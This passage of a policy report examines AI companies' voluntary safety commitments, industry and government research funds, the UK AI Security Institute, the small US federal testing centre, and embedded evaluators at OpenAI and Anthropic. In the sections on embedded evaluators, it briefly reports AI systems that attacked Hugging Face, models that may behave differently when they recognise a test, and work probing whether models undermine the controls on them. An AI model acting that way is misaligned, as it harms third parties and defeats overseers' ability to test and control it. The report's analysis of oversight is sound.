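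Participation therefore still looks like the better explanation of the disagreement. Walmart acted alone, and support rose slightly even though two of the three laws were bans. But the effect of a whole industry acting together may be tiny among ordinary voters. Kim and colleagues did not retest activists or officials, so the Stanford findings on those two groups stand but have not been replicated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary programmes might still help companies lobby regulators, or might lead activists to campaign against companies instead of for laws.

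Companies' promises hardly reduce public support for law, and exposing them as empty hardly restores it. Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019 about plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. Respondents read either a neutral text, a description of the industry's voluntary measures, or that description followed by an accusation of greenwashing, which means exaggerating or misrepresenting such measures. The retailers' measures were modest, amounting to almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste.

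The accusation made people think self-regulation was less effective and doubt that profit and environmental protection go together, but it only slightly increased their support for government action. People on the political right responded most, much as conservatives had in Dana and Nadler's studies, perhaps because the news fitted their existing views least. Kolcava concludes that sudden shifts in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest, and that petitions and organised campaigns still matter.

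### How the motive changes when a regulator is active

Surveys record opinions at one moment, while companies, activists and governments respond to one another over time. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model this as a game with three players:

1. A firm has a profitable practice that others consider harmful. It can continue or give the practice up voluntarily.
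2. An activist can start a boycott, keep it going or end it. The boycott costs the firm money, and the activist has to spend time and effort on it.
3. A regulator can impose a rule or wait. Imposing one has administrative costs, which the regulator saves if the firm acts first.

The prospect of self-regulation saves public money but also causes delay. The regulator has a reason to wait in case the firm acts, and the firm profits from each month that neither does.

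A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how long this can last. Let *h* be the harm done in a month, *k* the administrative cost of a rule, and *s* the chance that the firm reforms itself that month. By waiting a month the regulator accepts *h* for a chance *s* of saving *k*, so it is indifferent when *h* = *s* × *k*. For the firm, let *c* be the monthly cost of behaving better, *D* the extra loss if the government imposes the rule, and *q* the chance that it does so that month. The firm is indifferent when *c* = *q* × *D*. In equilibrium, then,

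*s* = *h*/*k* and *q* = *c*/*D*.

With *h* = 1, *k* = 10, *c* = 1 and *D* = 20, the firm has a 10% chance of acting in any month and the regulator a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, so the average wait is about seven months. If a rule costs the regulator four times as much, the firm's monthly chance of acting, *s*, drops to 2.5% and the average wait rises to nearly 14 months. The firm can wait longer because the regulator will tolerate more delay to avoid the expense. In this simple version, company money that made rules cheaper to write and enforce would also speed up voluntary action.

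In Egorov and Harstad's model, a firm's motive for regulating itself depends on whether the regulator is active. If the regulator is inactive, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. The ability to boycott then hurts firms and helps activists, who would otherwise get nothing. If the regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to avoid a public rule. Boycotts and self-regulation then benefit firms and harm activists, who could have expected a rule and may now wait longer for any change. The model is consistent with the United States having more activism and self-regulation and Europe relying more on public regulation.

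The same voluntary programme can therefore be a gain in one country and a loss in another. Where no regulator is active, a company has no imminent law to pre-empt, so it makes little sense to object to its programme on that ground. But the programme will be only as good as the threat of a boycott, which is weak against an AI developer that earns almost nothing in the country.

Egorov and Harstad's comparison takes the presence or absence of an active regulator as given, so it leaves out the risk that self-regulation removes the pressure to create one. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk because they took place in rich countries with working governments, where participants who were asked about a ban could assume that someone would enforce it.

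### Voluntary commitments on AI

Experiments on AI have tested closely related questions, but not company commitments themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This randomization lets the researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

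Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. Their preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large, and it came from China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred company self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans showed no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the results in Brazil and South Africa with earlier research finding that people favour private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. If that is right, voluntary AI commitments may meet least resistance in the countries where the government is least able to check them. People in all seven countries still wanted AI regulated in some form.

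American voters prefer compulsory rules to voluntary ones by a wide margin when a poll asks them to choose. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. The survey measured these preferences without telling respondents what companies are doing.

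The same survey contains a closer parallel to the Stanford study. In it, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included compulsory safeguards. Support for a ban thus depends heavily on the alternative offered, as the tuna and plastics questions suggest, although here the milder option was itself regulation.

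Favourable information can also reduce support for regulating AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. These messages described the technology's benefits, whereas a safety commitment also reminds people of a danger.

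Public distrust of companies' motives is another obstacle to pre-emption in AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that only 9.1% thought the rules AI companies propose are designed mainly to protect the public. In Kolcava's framework, such distrust keeps *L* low, so a promise reduces demand for law less. AI is also a more prominent issue than bee-killing insecticides, and people with firm views are harder to persuade.

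Safety funding also differs from the programmes in these experiments in that voters can understand a 25% fall in bird deaths but have little idea what a company's spending on model tests achieves. A developer paying for its own testing resembles the Walmart case, and would probably leave public support for regulation about the same or raise it slightly by showing that such tests are practical. A joint fund or shared promise, such as the White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is closer to the whole-industry case and more likely to pre-empt regulation, though developers outside it weaken the effect.

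The risk is probably greater among officials than among voters, because few voters will hear of a testing grant, while the officials who decide whether to ask for more public testers will know about it in detail. The Stanford study found that voluntary programmes could change officials' views on bans. But none of these experiments measured officials' views on whether a regulator should get a bigger budget or more staff, the decision that company-funded safety work is most likely to affect.

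## Research funds: the industry's AI Safety Fund and Britain's AI Security Institute

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay into two funds for AI safety research. An industry association manages the AI Safety Fund, and the British government manages the Alignment Project. Because the donors overlap so much, comparing the two funds is a rough test of whether it matters who manages the money.

### The industry's fund

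The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' own association, says on its page *AI Safety Fund* that the money came from its founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The page gives only the total, not each donor's share.

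An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. There is no sign that the companies were seeking more control, but the change removed the only organisation between the donors and the researchers. The companies' association now manages grants for research into the companies' own products.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a second round of 11 grants worth more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. It had invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and received more than 100. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* refers to a rigorous review process but does not name the reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell whether independent scientists or people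 from the donor companies chose the grantees.

The fund has still produced something a regulator can use. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images. Testers use the questions to measure how well an AI model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists regulatory bodies, academics and companies' safety teams among those who can obtain the questions.

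A government that wanted such a test would otherwise have to find virologists to write and check it. The test therefore adds to regulators' expertise, but it gives them no new powers, and they still need someone who can tell when it has become too easy.

The fund's other early work is harder for outsiders to use. The company Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in June 2025 the Forum was withholding them until it had checked whether publishing them would be dangerous. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, also paid for a large laboratory study in which novices attempted a multi-step biological procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide whether and when to release them. This is better than leaving the decision to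 the donors, because the results might reflect badly on their products.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants again in the second round. The field is small, and they may have been the best candidates. But an evaluator that returns to the same donors for each project has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Forum announced no new contributions with the second round, and it plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

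### The British fund

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government directorate that tests advanced AI models. In May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The American federal testing centre was due to receive about $10 million for the year. In October the British government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

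AISI therefore has more money and expert staff than most AI regulators could expect to get. But it has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. This spring its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI reported the problem to OpenAI but could not have ordered the company to fix it.

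The Alignment Project is AISI's grant programme for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million (about 21%) from OpenAI. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

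*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the AI Security Institute chose the projects. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

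By helping with the process, AISI's researchers learned what 101 teams wanted to do and why, and they can use that knowledge when they advise ministers. A company that gave the same sum directly to universities would have kept this knowledge for itself.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Just over $10 million | £27 million |
| Manager | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | AISI |
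| Funders other than companies | Charities and an individual donor | Charities and public bodies in three countries |
| Most recent round | 11 grants from over 100 proposals | 60 grants from over 800 applications |
| Who chose | Unnamed reviewers | AISI staff, unnamed expert reviewers and a moderation board, with a named advisory board |
| What comes next | Narrow projects, until the money runs out | No similar round likely in 2026 |

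Government management did not remove every conflict of interest. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the seven members of the project's advisory board, one of whom works at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Another is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. He may have had no part in that decision, but AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled such cases. It did at least publish the board members' names, so anyone can check them against the list of winners.

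Public management did not make the grants reliable either. In February AISI promised to open applications for another round in the summer. It later told applicants on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI's gift is too small to be much evidence about crowding out. It equals about 1.6% of AISI's £360 million in funding, so the Treasury could hardly have used it to justify cutting the institute's budget. The gift also deserves little credit for the extra £120 million that came eight months later. Hürriyet Daily News links the new spending to public concern over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. This fits the argument that visible failures lead governments to spend more on safety.

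### What a credit is worth

Companies offered Britain much larger sums in October 2026, mostly in kind. The government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, made up as follows:

| Source | Amount | Form |
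|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |

A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's AI model. The company states its value at the price customers pay, which usually differs from both the company's cost of providing the credit and the credit's worth to the laboratory.

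Let *F* be the face value of the credits and *d* the share of them that the laboratory would have bought anyway. The company loses those sales in full. The remaining credits cost it only the expense of running the model, which is *m* for each pound of face value. The cost to the company is then

*F* × [*d* + *m*(1 − *d*)].

The laboratory saves the money it would have spent, and it also gets extra use of the model. Each pound of extra use is worth *v* to the laboratory, and *v* is below 1, or it would have paid for that use itself. The value to the laboratory is

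*F* × [*d* + *v*(1 − *d*)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gives the laboratory £100 million in credits. The laboratory would have bought £20 million of them anyway, and the other £80 million pays for extra use, which it values at 50p per pound. Running the model costs the company 40p per pound of face value. The gift then costs the company £52 million, made up of £20 million in lost sales and £32 million to run the model for the extra use. It is worth £60 million to the laboratory, which saves £20 million and gets extra use worth £40 million.

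The headline figure overstates the gift in this example, but the gift still makes sense whenever *v* is greater than *m*, as it is here, because it is then worth more to the laboratory than it costs the company. If the company is short of computing and has to turn away paying customers, *m* rises towards 1 and the gift may cost nearly the full £100 million. If the laboratory has little use for so many credits, *v* may fall below *m*, and a smaller gift of cash would help it more.

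Credits also can't pay salaries or rent, so the £100 million of public money matters more than its one-third share suggests. It can pay for people who know how to use the credits, and it should keep the laboratory running if a company withdraws. But a laboratory that has built its methods around two companies' models will find it expensive to change supplier, and it may start paying those companies for access when the credits run out.

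The formula leaves out access to models that a company does not sell to the public. Cash cannot buy such access, so it could be the most valuable part of both companies' offers.

The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent nonprofit, outside the civil service. The Cabinet Office wants it to move as fast as a company, and independence may help it hire. But the expertise will belong to the lab, which ministers will not directly control, and the government hopes philanthropists will help fund it. The companies have little reason to interfere with most of its planned work, such as spotting outbreaks early.

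A more sensitive task for the laboratory will be to help Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines". The laboratory's partners will include Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, and such companies have an interest in those rules. The regulator would gain advice it may not be able to afford otherwise, but it would need to know which partners helped produce it. When the government announced the plan, it had not yet named the laboratory's scientific advisory committee.

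### Nvidia's computing pledge

Ten days before the Biosecurity Lab's launch, the American chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million for AI safety research in Britain. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the pledge as $50 million a year for five years, intended for academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI's abilities and its safety must improve together.

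Researchers will receive computing capacity rather than grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). British cloud companies will supply it, but Nvidia had not settled which ones or on what terms. The projects include one led by Oxford University and another by University College London. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, also lists Imperial College London as a beneficiary. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups, whose work ranges from drug design to quantum computing and has little to do with AI safety.

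Giving universities computing power makes sense because they often can't afford to experiment on large models. The cost to Nvidia will depend on terms that aren't settled yet. Cloud companies that specialise in AI mostly run on Nvidia's chips, so some of the money Nvidia spends may return to it as hardware orders.

Who receives the support matters more for Britain's regulatory capacity than how much it costs. The $250 million is worth about £186 million at October's exchange rate. Adding the credits for the Biosecurity Lab brings the in-kind support that companies promised within two weeks to as much as £386 million. That is more than the total of £360 million reported for AISI in May, though the sums cover different periods. Most of the support will go to universities and an independent laboratory, which can produce research that AISI uses and train people it later hires, but can also compete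 with it for those people.

### Access that the budget cannot buy

AISI depends on the companies for access to their models, which its budget does not cover. Since 2023 the leading developers have let it test their models before release, but they do so voluntarily. This arrangement worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

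In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's report of the request, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. An American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, a later model, from AISI. The company wrote that it was working with the American government to expand access to partners abroad "as quickly as possible".

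AISI had the same public funding and much the same staff throughout those five months, and the government was about to give it more money. A foreign government caused the interruption, which neither AISI nor the companies had asked for. A delay may do less harm than a refusal if AISI gets the model before most users do. But early testing is useful mainly because it leaves time to fix faults, and each week of delay reduces that time.

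A British law could require developers to provide their models for testing before selling them in Britain. AISI would then have a legal right to access instead of relying on developers' goodwill. But a developer that received conflicting orders from the British and American governments might obey its home government, or delay selling its model in Britain. A home government's power over its companies can help people in weak states, but in this case it reduced what a capable foreign state could find out.

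The Biosecurity Lab may face the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to advanced models just a month after the White House's request, and models that help with biology are among those a government is most likely to restrict. If the American government objected, the credits might pay only for models that any customer can use.

### Losing staff to a richer nonprofit

AISI can also lose its experts. In 2026 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left to start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research with a large office in Berkeley, California. Two other members of AISI's Alignment Team, which ran the Alignment Project, are also founders, and more of its researchers joined them.

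The money for this came from a philanthropic foundation, not an AI company. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and a further $52 million that depends on how well the new organisation hires and how much computing it needs. The application took six weeks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the foundation's largest AI safety grant. At October's exchange rate, the grant was worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million and almost exactly the amount the government added to AISI's budget that month.

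Pay probably made the move easier. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many left much higher salaries at AI companies to work there. Resolution pays well above the usual rate at nonprofits and universities, and Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to consider higher salaries to compete for talent. A government department can't easily match this, because a large pay rise for one team causes resentment among other public employees.

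Irving would presumably have left AISI without the grant. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he was leaving to return to California for family reasons, calls AISI his favourite job so far and says he will go on advising it. The grant matters more for the colleagues who joined him, some of whom might have stayed if they had not had a well-funded organisation to go to.

Resolution, in Berkeley, intends to publish most of its research, so AISI will still be able to read it, but AISI loses people who can explain that research to ministers in person. By the end of his time at AISI, Irving was spending only about 20% of his time on alignment. He spent the rest advising most of AISI's research teams, and he also took part in meetings about how the government should deal with AI.

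Resolution's founders also chose to stay out of the AI companies, partly so that they could sound the alarm if alignment turned out to be too hard. "We might need to yell," they write. But they still depend on the companies for access to the most advanced models, and they expect that companies may refuse to share these or may not be free to decide. They also hope for money from the OpenAI Foundation and from the wealth that Anthropic's stock-market listing will create. Stan (2026) likewise reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of philanthropic safety funding depends on AI companies' listings. Donors who got rich from an AI company may be willing to fund its critics, but they will have more to give when its shares do well.

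### Who sets the research agenda

Donors can influence research without telling anyone what to find. In Wei and colleagues' interviews on regulatory capture, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and away from others, more than any other channel. It came up in 15 of 17 interviews, while lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13. Wei and colleagues interviewed no one then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they chose their experts partly through personal referrals. The counts therefore show which channels well-informed outsiders worry about, but cannot measure how much influence companies have.

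Several of the mechanisms they describe apply to research funds. University researchers who need a company's computing power may choose projects that are useful to it. One former congressional staffer pointed out that companies find it easier to support people who already agree with them than to pay anyone to change their mind. For example, in a group of ten honest researchers, five might think testing by companies is enough while five want the state to license AI models. If a company funds only the first five, they will publish more and train more students. After ten years the field will lean towards company testing, even though all ten wrote only what they believed.

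Companies can also set the agenda by choosing how to measure harm, which is a risk with the Virology Capabilities Test. A regulator that adopts the test saves a great deal of work but also accepts its developers' view of what to look for. A model that does badly on virology questions may still be dangerous in some other way. The remedy is to employ staff who can write a different test.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of these channels, warns that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can show that companies use these methods, but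 they are weaker evidence that the methods work, because journalists rarely learn why an official made a decision.

Of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues examined, 383 had authors at AI companies and 795 had authors at universities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety research than any of the universities did.

Strauss and colleagues then searched the generative AI papers in their collection for work on areas where deployed systems may do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these areas. On misinformation, the companies were credited with the equivalent of 8 papers and the universities with 53.

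This fits the suspicion that companies avoid studying harms for which someone might sue them. But the universities' figure was only 6%, so company employment cannot be the main explanation for the neglect. Lack of data may explain more of it, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and outside researchers see only fragments. The method is also rough, because it relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, and a paper can deal with medical errors without using any of those keywords. The data end in March 2025.

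The two funds mostly stay within the areas that companies already favour. Judging by their titles, most of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects from December 2025 concern biological threats, cyberattacks or the behaviour of AI agents, and none is about hospitals, banks or misinformation. The Alignment Project moves money into government, but the money still goes to a subject that companies already study heavily. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' research was concentrated on alignment and testing.

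The Alignment Project did widen the range of methods. Resolution's founders complain that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, almost all experimental. The project also funded mathematics and economics, including work by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on designing rules and incentives for AI systems. OpenAI said it contributed because independent teams should test different assumptions. A company may gain from ideas its own managers would never have funded, so its interests and the public's can coincide here.

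AISI's own research departs further from the companies' agenda. In 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of only six company papers on persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar effects on behaviour. A company that sells chatbots has little reason to want more. AISI could study the subject without first persuading a donor to fund it.

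## Company-paid AI testing and the small federal centre in the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute has expert staff but cannot order a company to do anything. The American government has made a developer withdraw two models, but it spends far less on testing AI models than Britain does. Private evaluators now do much of the most thorough testing of American models, on terms they negotiate with the developers.

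### A small office in the standards agency

The federal testing centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

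CAISI cannot require anyone to submit a model. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let it test their major new models before and after release. The centre depends less on companies when anyone can download their models. In 2025 it evaluated several such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published the results.

Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, the same spending agreement gave NIST $1.85 billion in total, $392 million more than the year before. The centre's maximum was about 0.5% of a growing budget, so a general shortage of money cannot explain why the centre is so small.

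If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 and leaves almost nothing for computing. Anthropic has let six METR employees work inside the company. Putting a federal team of that size at each of six leading developers would take 36 people.

Some members of Congress want a larger centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law. This would make it harder for an administration to reorganise or close the centre, which no statute currently requires. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to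 remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provides the money in separate bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other science agencies. The House version would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary. Neither general support for AI nor a total for NIST guarantees CAISI a larger share.

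### A centre without a permanent leader

CAISI had other problems besides money. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November published by ABC News. The centre had also lost staff and stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

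Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a more formal plan. Under that plan, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and its cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

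Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISI could gain staff and access but still lose the independence to publish unwelcome results. Outsiders would find that loss hard to detect as long as the centre publishes nothing.

The same ABC News report compares AI with cars. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards, whether or not a manufacturer likes the results. CAISI, however, needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the public currently learns little about what the centre finds.

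### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers promised closer outside checks in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

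Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a technical case for letting evaluators in earlier. It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company also uses its models internally long before it sells them, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. A regulator that tests models only shortly before release will therefore miss some dangers, however good its tests are.

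Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

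OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will do different work:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the work will cover training, testing and internal use.
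- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

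Goodfire's role looks the least like a regulator's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Such work may improve safety a great deal, but it gives the public little independent information about OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee, partly to check for conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

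Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, and the terms do not name any government recipient.

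| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can redact | What reaches the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Anthropic | Anthropic, within limits and without a veto | The published report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with further investment by Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, which gives Accenture narrower publication rights than METR | What the companies publish |
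| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce pays its own staff, and OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement bars results on internal-only models | The published report, while the full findings go to a board committee |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Usually the company, as client | Each company | The contract decides | Unsettled: by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies |

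OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

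Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns from employees: OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limited its conclusions. A company has a legitimate interest in preventing the publication of gossip, but a regulator with legal powers could demand the records.

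### Auditors under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must have outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The six companies must also form internal safety teams by then, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

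On this timetable, companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are ready. An auditor can still examine a company without those standards, but the company will have more say over what the auditor looks for. Strict auditors are also less likely to win contracts if companies can choose freely and the government sets no minimum level of access.

The Accord commits Anthropic and the other signatories to working with independent external "auditors or evaluators", a phrase that covers very different kinds of work. An auditor usually checks a company's conduct against an agreed standard, while an evaluator may investigate an open question about a model. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the pilots do fulfil them, a company can satisfy the Accord with a six-week investigation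 whose limits it negotiated.

So far the Accord mostly provides the "tremendous self-policing" that Trump asked for. The Accord may still make it harder for a company to abandon outside checks quietly, because the White House wants them, rivals have promised them, and journalists have a date to ask about them. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces embarrassment rather than a fine, unless the government has some other way to put pressure on it.

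### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn before they have legal powers. Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that covered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public accounts of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

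Regulators need this kind of expertise to notice when a company's conclusion may be right but its argument is weak. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have approved the report, and might then have approved a similar argument about a more dangerous model.

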